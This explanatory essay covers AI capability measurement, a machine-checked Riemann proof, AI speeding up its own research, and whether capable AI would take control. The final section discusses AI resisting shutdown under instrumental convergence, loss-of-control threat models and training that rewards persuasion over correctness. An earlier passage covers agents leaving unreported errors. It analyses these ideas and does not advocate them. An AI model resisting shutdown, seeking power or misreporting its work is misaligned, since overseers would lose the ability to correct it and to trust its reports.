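Since May 2026, METR's chart has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and only five of its 228 tasks take people that long. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. METR researcher David Rein wrote of the result for Opus 4.6, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee concludes that nobody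 can tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real or a statistical accident.

METR tried to extend the scale in November, in work that appears in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. METR added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

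### What a clean test leaves out

METR's main series covers only computing tasks, chosen because they are self-contained and software can score them. The people METR times on these tasks know little about the project beforehand, so it compares them to new hires or freelancers. A colleague who knows the code might finish a two-hour task on METR's scale in much less time. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when an automatic check scored it.

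Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that, because of these problems, the measure provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of office workers. In METR's original tasks, agents never had to deal with other agents, seldom had to conserve a scarce resource, and seldom faced a penalty for a mistake. He also objects that METR timed a small and biased sample of people.

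His criticism of the hours themselves is hard to answer, but the growth rate might still be right. Suppose an agent's horizon for real work is only a tenth of its horizon on METR's tasks. If that fraction stays the same, the horizon for real work doubles just as often and reaches any given length a little over three doublings later. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and general computer use, and found similar exponential trends at very different absolute lengths. Those were also benchmark tests, though, and the fraction might be shrinking for ordinary work.

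### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Test results are clearest in mathematics. By September 2026, AI systems had solved nearly all the FrontierMath problems, but these have known answers, unlike the Riemann hypothesis, which was still open.

The hypothesis concerns prime numbers, such as 2, 3, 5 and 7, which get rarer at a regular average rate, but with irregularities. Bernhard Riemann connected these irregularities to the zeros of the zeta function. He conjectured that, apart from a familiar set, all the zeros lie on one line in the complex plane. Checking billions of zeros cannot establish this, because there are infinitely many.

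Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician behind the proof, worked on the problem with Claude for about six weeks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). He said that he directed the research towards a promising approach, and that Claude then made advances involving some mathematics beyond his command. He released the result on 20 November as about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

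A human referee couldn't read that much, so software did the checking. Lean's small core program, the kernel, tests each step against the rules of logic. Other people have written versions of the kernel in several programming languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out. Unlike Claude, Lean doesn't work by statistical prediction, so it is unlikely to make the same mistakes.

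The organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, announced on 21 November that the proof was correct. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they used several checkers. Two of these come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof. The groups also confirmed that the statement in the code was the Riemann hypothesis. This matters because a program can run perfectly while proving a weaker or different statement, as MeNow's *Claude face à Riemann* notes.

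Andrew Sutherland of MIT kept a public log of further checks. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reported that by 22 November the log showed that all 175,187 files compiled and that the main theorems relied only on three standard axioms. Someone had also rebuilt the project on an isolated computer and got an identical file of more than 61 billion bytes. Inc. Russia reported that Sutherland finished his checks within a week of the release. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors.

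The joint statement certifies the classical hypothesis. Alpöge also claims a much broader version, the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which the certificate does not mention.

Nobody, including Alpöge, yet understands the whole argument. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes the Fields medallist James Maynard, who was "super excited" but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI. Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. At 40 lines a page, that is still 1,900 pages. The Clay Mathematics Institute considers awarding its prize only after a proof has been published, at least two years have passed and mathematicians generally accept it.

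The theorem is about as certain as mathematics gets, but it is less clear how much of the credit belongs to Claude. Alpöge used an internal version of the model and knew which direction to steer it. No one has shown that Claude would have reached the result alone, or that a subscriber could reproduce it by typing in the question.

Other results of the season rest on weaker evidence. ENTER.CO describes OpenAI's September claim as a solution to part of another Millennium problem, reportedly achieved with 10,000 AI systems for $15 million. Before the Riemann proof, Gebru and Bender (2026) argued in *「超知能」近づく？ AI企業の誇大宣伝にだまされるな*, an opinion piece in the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review, that the summer's mathematical results had turned out less novel than they looked. Their advice to distrust company announcements was sound, but it applies poorly to the Riemann proof, which people outside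 Anthropic have checked.

Physics has no equivalent of Lean, the software that checks mathematical proofs. On 25 November the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran released an 83-page paper, written with GPT-6 Astra, on a new mathematical approach to quantum gravity. Software might one day verify the paper's algebra, but it couldn't establish whether gravity behaves that way. Physicists are still debating the theory.

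### Nine minutes at Google, sixteen at OpenAI

In November 2026 the writer Ramez Naam compared the benchmark trend with what happens when AI companies' own staff give agents work. Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, used figures that OpenAI and Google had published on how often agents succeed at tasks of different lengths. From these he found the length at which success reaches 80%. It was about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. (Anthropic has published nothing comparable, and Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that it redacted the most important evidence from METR's recent study of the company.)

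Naam's figure for OpenAI is higher than the one the company's data give directly. Some tasks fail because a researcher's request is ambiguous or impossible, or because a software tool breaks. He adjusted for these possible causes, which raised the success rate and so lengthened the horizon. He says the uncertainty in this adjustment doesn't change his conclusions much.

To compare the result with METR's scale, he estimated horizons for models that METR hadn't reliably measured, using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's single score combining many benchmarks. Among models METR had tested, the 80% horizon roughly doubled with every five points of ECI. If one model had a two-hour horizon, he would therefore estimate eight hours for a model ten points higher. By this method, the benchmark trend implies a horizon of about nine hours at OpenAI, 33 times as long as the real one, and about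 six hours at Google, 41 times as long.

Part of the gap is to be expected because METR bases task length on a "new hire", while a company's researchers presumably judge it by their own speed. Naam acknowledges that a new hire may need up to ten times as long as an expert who knows the project. Dividing the gap by ten still leaves a three- to fourfold difference.

A defender of the trend can also argue that a factor of 33 is only five doublings. At one doubling every four months, performance on real work would reach today's benchmark figure in 20 months. Naam replies that real work isn't improving that fast. He finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than an extrapolation of METR's chart predicts.

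OpenAI's published summary allows a rough check on this. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts success on two-to-four-hour tasks at 23% in March and 46% in October, and on four-to-eight-hour tasks at 13% and 35%. Take the two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, and run METR's type of curve through them:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
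| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

On these figures the 50% horizon doubles every five months, close to METR's rate, while the 80% horizon hardly changes. Naam and the people he criticises could then both be right, but about different success rates. Agents would be getting much better at hard jobs while still failing a persistent share of easy ones. However, the curve is drawn through only two points, and the 80% figures lie well outside the data, so the agreement with Naam's 16 minutes may be partly luck.

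Figures from real work are also hard to interpret because the work changes. Researchers who see agents improve will probably give them harder tasks, including harder tasks of the same length, which would hide some of the improvement. They may also learn which tasks to keep for themselves, which would exaggerate the improvement. METR's fixed set of tasks avoids both problems.

Newsroom America reports that people disagree about how to interpret the gap. The essayist Richard Hanania sides with Naam. In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, he quotes a critic who had argued that powerful AI is close because METR's horizon, ECI and similar measures are growing, and replies that Naam's chart shows such graphs can mislead. The chart certainly weakens any argument based on converting benchmark results directly into months of human work, but it doesn't refute the expectation of fast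 progress, since the success rates at OpenAI at least doubled in seven months.

### Where machines are still weak

OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% that involved launching one, and 25% that involved writing code to serve a model to users. Success rates varied much less with task length, so length alone doesn't explain why serving code is hard.

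Vague goals are probably one reason models do badly at some tasks. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Training on answers that software can check helps little with such work, because no software can quickly check whether a research question is good. METR now rates the newest models, such as Opus 5.5, as "borderline above the bar" for designing tests, while models a year earlier were clearly below it.

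Agents also make mistakes that they don't report. According to TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), assignments at OpenAI that look complete can contain errors that take people a lot of work to fix. Mistakes add up over a long project. If each of ten steps has an 80% chance of success and nobody catches the errors, the whole project succeeds about 11% of the time.

More money doesn't always make up for this. In a METR experiment in mid-2026, six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model, starting from a version that volunteers had already improved many times. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the two best, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, gained about 1% and 1.5% with budgets of up to $10,000 a run. METR estimates that each 1% costs about $2,500 when people do the work, but calls this figure very uncertain. Agents were often more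 cost-effective for small, cheap improvements, and people for larger ones. Stronger models have come out since the experiment.

Newer models don't improve at everything. Zvi found in *AI #197* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was more intelligent than its predecessors but less useful in many ways.

Learning on the job is harder to judge, because METR designed its method to leave it out. An employee who struggles in her first week may be twice as fast by her third month because she has learned whom to ask and which parts of the code break. A model's weights normally stay fixed once training ends. An agent can keep notes and read them later, but a test made of separate tasks doesn't show how far notes can replace practice.

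METR's time horizons don't measure physical work such as plumbing or nursing. The lack of a body also limits models' use in science, because somebody still has to run the experiments a model designs.

### Surpassing the brain at what?

In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) argues that nobody knows how to plot machine ability as a line that will cross the human level on some date. Unlike an extra degree Celsius, which is always the same amount of extra heat, an extra point on an AI test is not always the same amount of extra ability. Scores can usually show which of two models is better, but not how many times better it is or whether progress is speeding up. Measuring ability by how many hours tasks take people may not solve this problem, because an extra hour needn't mean the same amount of ability at every point on the scale. The growth rate METR measured this way also changed when it changed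 its tasks.

An AI system with a low success rate can also be very useful. Lewis observes that any success would be transformative in a task such as making scientific breakthroughs. If a system produces 1,000 attempted proofs and 999 are wrong, the proof checker Lean can reject those and leave one new theorem. But a system that outperforms every living mathematician on one problem may still be too unreliable to control a power station unsupervised, where people may die even if it makes the right decision 999 times in 1,000.

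Machines have not surpassed the brain by the standard of high-level machine intelligence, which covers every task. The date when they do will depend on the ability they learn last, which may be as ordinary as noticing that an instruction makes no sense. Until then, people can supply the missing ability, as Alpöge did when he chose the approach, so a person and a machine working together can do things that neither could do alone.

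## Whether AI is speeding up its own development

People and machines now work together on AI research, so machines may help develop the abilities that AI still lacks. If better AI speeds up the research that improves AI, anyone who simply extends past trends will expect those abilities later than they arrive.

I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Turing to break German codes, described this possibility in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that there would be an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. He called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough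 to tell us how to keep it under control.

The explosion doesn't necessarily follow from each machine being able to design a better one. If the first redesign makes a machine 10% better, the next 5%, the next 2.5%, and so on, the machines will improve forever but never get more than about 21% better than the original. The explosion depends on how much harder the next improvement is to find, compared with how much the last one helps in finding it.

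### Faster and faster, or slower and slower

A simple model of this holds the supply of computers fixed and has AI systems do all the research. Each time the total research effort to date doubles, the quality of the software doubles r times, where quality means how much work the software gets out of a given computer. If r is 2, doubling the total effort makes the software four times as good. If r is 0.5, making the software twice as good takes four times the total effort.

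Each doubling of quality therefore requires total effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so it takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the previous doubling. But the software itself supplies the effort, and it works twice as fast after each doubling, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The doublings come faster and faster if r is above 1, and slower and slower if r is below 1.

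Here is what happens if the first doubling takes six months:

| r | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 months | 8 days | 20 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 8 months | 7 years | 27 years |

In every row, ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as good, and only the time they take differs. At r = 2, infinitely many doublings would fit into less than 21 months. Genewein and colleagues call this hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises as the quantity grows. They add that in finite natural systems something usually slows the growth long before it becomes infinite, which gives an S-shaped curve. Nobody knows where the curve would bend for AI research. If it bent only after a thousandfold improvement, people living through it would hardly notice the difference from an explosion.

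Estimates of r are rough. Epoch AI found that in computer vision, each doubling in the number of researchers went with about 1.4 doublings in training efficiency. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, adjusted this figure for several differences between that history and an explosion, including the fixed supply of computers, and arrived at a median of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. If the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings would take a little over three years at the median, 15 months at the top of his range and about 9,000 years at the bottom. The estimates leave an explosion possible, and perhaps slightly more likely than not under the model's assumptions, but the range is too wide to tell whether one would happen.

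The philosopher David Thorstad argued in a 2024 paper that believers in the explosion have not given nearly enough evidence for such extraordinary growth. One of his reasons is that good ideas get harder to find. Doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. This example is weaker evidence against an explosion than it seems, because an eighteenfold increase is only about four doublings of effort, and chip density doubled about twenty times in the same period. Density therefore doubled about five times for each doubling of effort, which makes r for chips about 5.

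Thorstad's argument that ability grows more slowly than its inputs is stronger. Chess programs, for instance, have improved at a roughly steady rate while the computing power behind them grew exponentially. The model partly avoids this problem, because doubling the software's efficiency allows twice as many copies of an AI researcher to run at once, even if no copy is cleverer. But twice as many researchers won't make twice as much progress if they repeat each other's work or have to wait for shared computers to test their ideas.

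### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Until recently the argument had to rely on models like this one, because AI did little of the research. METR has now tried to measure the effect directly. Its staff examined Anthropic's research at the company's invitation from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their assessment on 5 November. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes it at length (RSI is recursive self-improvement). They saw test scores for unreleased models, data on training compute and algorithms, counts of code, and spending on AI agents, and held about 15 interviews with key Anthropic staff. METR takes no payment for this work, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

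The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After considering the rest of the evidence, METR's staff concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

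Much of this acceleration is invisible from outside. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October. Anthropic's documentation for Haiku 5.5, a released model, put the acceleration at 1.7 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes the newer models. Zvi concedes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump in early 2026, when Claude Mythos appeared, and otherwise no change of pace.

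Faster progress at a company that uses a lot of AI doesn't show that AI is the cause. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause. It attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but says this number is very uncertain. It thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic had credited human researchers, not AI assistance, with the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview. Staff told METR that AI still speeds up research mainly by assisting people, although there are signs that fully autonomous work will soon matter more.

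Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic, which had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details are commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. He also promised a report "in the coming weeks" with Anthropic's own analysis of its pace, which would be useful but wouldn't be independent confirmation.

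The evidence might not persuade everyone even without the redactions. According to METR's summary, reproduced in German translation in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, much of the redacted material allowed several plausible interpretations, and both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to fit it together. The public has to rely on METR's judgement much more than METR thinks ideal.

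Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so it had a reason to want its research to look fast. But METR also read public and private versions of the risk report Anthropic issued in August, and found that the public one "overall understates" the acceleration. One wouldn't expect that from a company exaggerating its speed for investors.

METR lists reasons why its estimate of the acceleration could be too high or too low. It could be too high if METR gave too little weight to causes other than AI, to AECI's focus on tasks that are easy to check, or to reasons why Anthropic's earlier growth was unusually slow. It could be too low if some growth rates have risen again recently, if automating more of the research speeds up progress further, or if AECI has missed some of the models' growing effect in the real world.

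### What the staff say about their own speed

Anthropic's employees report much larger effects than a doubling. In informal Slack polls in October, users of the company's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, double what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

METR calls these answers very weak evidence, because people put little effort into them and speeding up employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had similarly criticised a staff survey for its size, framing and coarse questions. People are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them 20% faster, when it had made them 19% slower. AI agents are far better now, but there is no reason to think that people have become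 better at estimating their effect.

The meaning of "12 times as productive" is also unclear. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers one exact definition, called serial labour acceleration. An acceleration of 4 means that Anthropic would be equally happy with no AI help if its technical staff could instead do everything, including meetings, thinking and writing, four times as fast. The post argues that Anthropic had probably not reached this level when it reported a fourfold gain. An employee who finishes a program in an hour instead of a day might honestly answer "8" in a poll and still spend most of the week on other things.

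Counting code gives a less subjective figure. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they had in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa of METR applied several economic models to this increase and concluded that, in all of them, coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output (Kwa 2026). He assumed that code is as good and as concise as it used to be. If agents write three lines where a person would have written one, the eightfold increase shrinks to less than threefold. Kwa says that others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

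### From a doubled pace to tenfold faster researchers

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) asks how much faster researchers would have to work to double the overall pace. Her earlier forecast started from the brain's computing power. She now works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

Cotra treats overall progress as growth in effective compute. Suppose training compute grows fourfold a year and better algorithms make it go six times as far each year. Effective compute then grows 24-fold (4 × 6) a year. Doubling that pace means fitting two years' growth into one, a 576-fold increase (24 × 24). Training compute still grows only fourfold, so algorithms have to contribute a factor of 144, which would have taken 2.8 years at the old rate. Doubling the overall pace therefore requires algorithmic progress to be almost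 three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times, because part of the acceleration may have other causes.

Researchers also need computers to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and computing power for experiments are about equally important, and combines them using a Cobb-Douglas model, a standard formula in economics. In this model, the rate of progress is proportional to the square root of labour multiplied by the square root of experiment compute. If compute stays fixed, doubling the rate takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times.

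Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Before AI helped much, companies made up for this by hiring more people and buying more computers. To keep up a faster pace without more compute, they need labour to grow faster. Anthropic has been working at this faster pace for months, so Cotra guesses that the necessary speed-up is now about tenfold.

A tenfold speed-up, as she means it, is as if researchers lived through ten days for each day that passed outside the building. This is different from giving each researcher nine extra colleagues, who would get in one another's way. She notes that the result agrees surprisingly well with the staff's answer of 12.

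The agreement is weak evidence because the square is a convenient assumption. The required speed-up before the easy ideas run out is between 3 and 5 if labour counts for two-thirds of research and experiments for one-third, but between 8 and 27 if those shares are reversed. The calculation could therefore have matched a wide range of answers to the poll.

Conversely, if it is hard to believe that Anthropic's researchers work ten times as fast, perhaps AI isn't doubling the pace of progress. Agents at OpenAI, after all, still fail at many short research tasks. A defender of Cotra could answer that a researcher can start fifty short tasks at once, discard the failures and still gain a great deal. The two companies' models and methods also differ, so OpenAI's results may not apply to Anthropic.

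Cotra thinks the acceleration could compound. If it does, she says, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. That extrapolation depends on the feedback staying strong at each step, which r was meant to measure.

### The AI Futures Project moves its dates to 2027

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, responded within days. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimates that METR's findings imply an acceleration of 1.7 times due to AI alone. (80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 is 0.72, which added to 1 gives about 1.7.) That is five months ahead of *AI 2027*, although events had until then moved more slowly than in the scenario.

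The forecasters had published their previous forecasts less than three months earlier. Even the most aggressive version of their model, with Kokotajlo's settings, had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by this much in November 2026. Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. That milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers than do without its automated ones. Now all the forecasters think AI will probably reach it in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows AI down. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work by the end of 2027.

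They used several methods to date the superhuman researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July to September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing effect of each ECI point on the speed of software research | July to December 2027 |
| Extend the staff's reports of their own productivity | Mid-2028 |
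| Keep only the runs of the old model that match a 1.7-fold acceleration now | February 2027 |

The last date is later if the runs must also match a smaller acceleration of 1.2 times in May. The dates agree fairly well, but the methods aren't independent. Most of them extend Anthropic's own numbers over a short period, and a mistake in METR's estimate would affect several of them.

The old model gave only a 4% chance of acceleration this large, so the model may be wrong, but METR's estimate may be wrong too. Suppose the 4% was reasonable, and that METR was five times as likely to reach its conclusion if the acceleration was really this large than if it was smaller. The chance that it really is this large is then 0.04 × 5 / (0.04 × 5 + 0.96), or about 17%. The factor of five is invented, and the forecasters can reasonably reply that their model was too rough for its 4% to be trusted that much.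 They are already looking for what it got wrong, though they have reached no firm conclusions. Still, filtering the old model's runs to match 1.7 treats METR's rough judgement as a fact.

Zvi reports that METR's team had also not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Zvi changed his own view only slightly. He thinks people at the AI companies had been saying for some time that things were moving this fast, and that outsiders should have believed them.

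### Catching up, spending more, and waiting for experiments

Other readings of the same data are less alarming. Naam agrees that Anthropic has accelerated, but thinks much of this came from catching up with its competitors. Catching up is easier than leading because a company can see that something is possible and often roughly how others did it. As a hypothetical example, suppose the leading models had been gaining 14 points a year on an index like AECI while Anthropic's gained 10. If Anthropic's then gained 19 a year, that would be 1.9 times their earlier rate but less than 1.4 times the leaders' rate.

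METR similarly says that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. But a company can only catch up until it reaches the front, and by early 2026 Anthropic's models were at the top of METR's chart. Catching up therefore explains the acceleration of late 2025 better than it explains the models Anthropic trained this autumn.

The rise of one company can also make a whole industry seem to accelerate. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* found that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in the first part of 2026. Yet throughout that period OpenAI grew three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. Total growth sped up because Anthropic came to account for a larger share of the revenue. Revenue doesn't measure ability, but the same caution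 applies to treating Anthropic's doubled pace as the pace of AI in general, since METR studied only one company.

The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano have another explanation. According to Naam, they find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to account for much of the acceleration, though their analysis does not determine how much of the gain came from AI. This need not contradict METR, which ruled out only faster growth in *training* compute. A company can also spend more on experiments, data, salaries and running AI agents. Spending on agents makes the two explanations hard to separate. If Anthropic spends ten times as much on agents that write its code, an economist might count this as spending and METR would count it as AI.

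If most of the acceleration came from rising investment, it will fade when investment grows more slowly, but if better models caused it, the next models should speed up development further.

The need for experiments is the bottleneck most likely to stop an explosion on a fixed supply of computers. If labour counts for only half of research, as Cotra assumes, software twice as good at research raises the research effort by only about 40%. The doublings then speed up only if r is above 2, instead of above 1. If r is 1.4, Epoch AI's figure, each doubling would take about 16% longer than the one before, and there would be no explosion.

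This may be too pessimistic, because better algorithms also reduce the computing power that experiments need. If researchers can train a test model with half the compute, they can run twice as many tests on the same machines. Better judgement about which experiments to run would have a similar effect. The supply of computers isn't fixed either. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks in algorithms, data, training or experiments over the next 12 months, but its view changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it is not confident of this conclusion. Anthropic redacted METR's supporting analysis.

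### Frictions and deliberate slowdown

Genewein and colleagues name other things that could slow progress. Cognitive tasks that still need people would delay everything that depends on them, although the delay would also increase the pressure to automate those tasks. More advanced systems might need much more compute, so a company could run fewer of them. If growth is exponential or faster, small errors in such assumptions lead to large errors in the date, and the researchers warn that a median forecast may then be of little use to decision-makers. They recommend tracking the amount of AI research that AI systems do, which would improve the forecasts with little effort.

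An explosion in AI capabilities inside the companies might also take years to affect much outside them. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) say they think this explosion is already happening. But they consider economic growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and think 4% to 5% is a more reasonable expectation. Amodei has suggested annual growth of 10% to 15%.

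People can also choose to slow down. In September, while METR's staff were working in his company, Amodei urged AI developers to improve their models more slowly so that safety measures could catch up. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, but Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia and President Trump did not. Lifland and colleagues want to go further, with an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If they got one, their date for 2027 would be wrong, but that wouldn't show that they had misunderstood the technology.

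There is little reason to count on AI companies to restrain themselves. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous models, once included a commitment not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous, but the company dropped it in version 3. According to Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic felt that blindly following such a principle while competitors pressed on would not make the world safer. Each company can use the same reasoning about the others, which is why supporters of a slowdown want governments or a joint agreement to impose it.

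The policy still has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Anthropic said in a document for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. To meet it, overall progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI must be a plausible cause. Cotra thinks METR's findings show that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Anthropic could disagree, because METR's range of 1.3 to 3 extends below 2 and because it is debatable which earlier period was the fastest.

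Any agreement to slow down would need a measure that outsiders can check. Zvi reports that OpenAI has proposed using the perplexity of its base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no further training. Perplexity measures how unsure a model is of the next piece of text. A model with a perplexity of 4 is as unsure, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. Perplexity would be easy to track, but developers also improve their models a great deal after the base stage, and a limit on perplexity alone wouldn't restrict those improvements.

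Amodei has since set out what he thinks AI legislation should include. The time governments have to act on such proposals depends heavily on r. In the example with r = 2, the first five doublings take 17 months and the last five take only three months. A government that needed a year to negotiate a limit would have to begin during the early doublings, when progress still looked fairly ordinary. At r = 0.7, the first five doublings take five years and the next five take 22 years, so governments would have plenty of time to see what was happening and debate it.

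## Whether more capable machines would take control

The pace of progress would matter much less if very capable machines kept doing what people told them. Greater intelligence doesn't automatically bring control. Governments employ physicists who are cleverer than the ministers they advise, but the ministers still make the decisions. A chess program can beat any human player without taking over anything, because it has no goals beyond the board and no way to act on the rest of the world.

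People who expect a takeover often compare us with chimpanzees, whose survival now depends on human decisions. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, calls this comparison suggestive but "far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice. A single person without education or tools would probably do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments, so human dominance must owe a lot to culture and technology. More importantly, chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people choose how to train AI systems and what to connect them to.

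The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by a panel of experts, defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. According to the report, this requires AI systems that can undermine human control, tend to use that ability, and have been deployed where they have the opportunity. Loss of control is broader than takeover because, as *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues, people can lose control without any AI gaining it. For example, a system that wrecked the payment networks and the power grid might leave nobody in charge.

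A system might undermine human control because someone told it to. The more common worry is that it would have goals its developers never intended, and that gaining power would help it achieve them.

### Intelligence and goals

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. Carlsmith gives the example of a program built to lose at chess. Making it more intelligent would make it better at losing, but it wouldn't start trying to win, even if it understood that people think winning is the point.

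The thesis is only about what is possible. In practice, intelligence and good goals might often go together, a point Carlsmith credits to Chalmers, and language models learn a great deal about human values from human writing. So the thesis means that we can't count on intelligence alone to produce good goals, but it doesn't show that bad ones are likely.

Training can produce goals that nobody wanted. Sometimes developers reward something that isn't quite what they want. In one experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people's feedback made AI systems better at convincing those people that an answer was right, but no better at answering correctly. Even with a suitable reward, an agent can learn the wrong goal. Researchers trained one to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place.

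### Why power would be useful

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro in 2008, and Bostrom in 2012, argued that some things are useful for almost any final goal, a thesis called instrumental convergence. A machine whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people from switching it off, even if it doesn't fear death, because it can't fetch coffee once it is off. It would also benefit from money, information, better software and protection against anyone who wanted to change its goal, and all of these are forms of power.

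Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, makes the idea precise by asking what we should expect an agent to choose if we know nothing about its goals. In a simple case, the agent can either let people switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or keep running and choose any of nine others. If each of the ten outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite, there is at least a 90% chance that it would rather keep running.

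Tarsney also proves that this kind of reasoning often gives no answer. If one option gives an agent a steelworks and another gives it a television station, nobody can tell which gives it more power without knowing what it wants to do. Absolute power is an exception, because it makes every outcome available, including the agent's favourite. He concludes that the thesis contains some truth but may be of limited use for prediction, and that it is more informative about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power.

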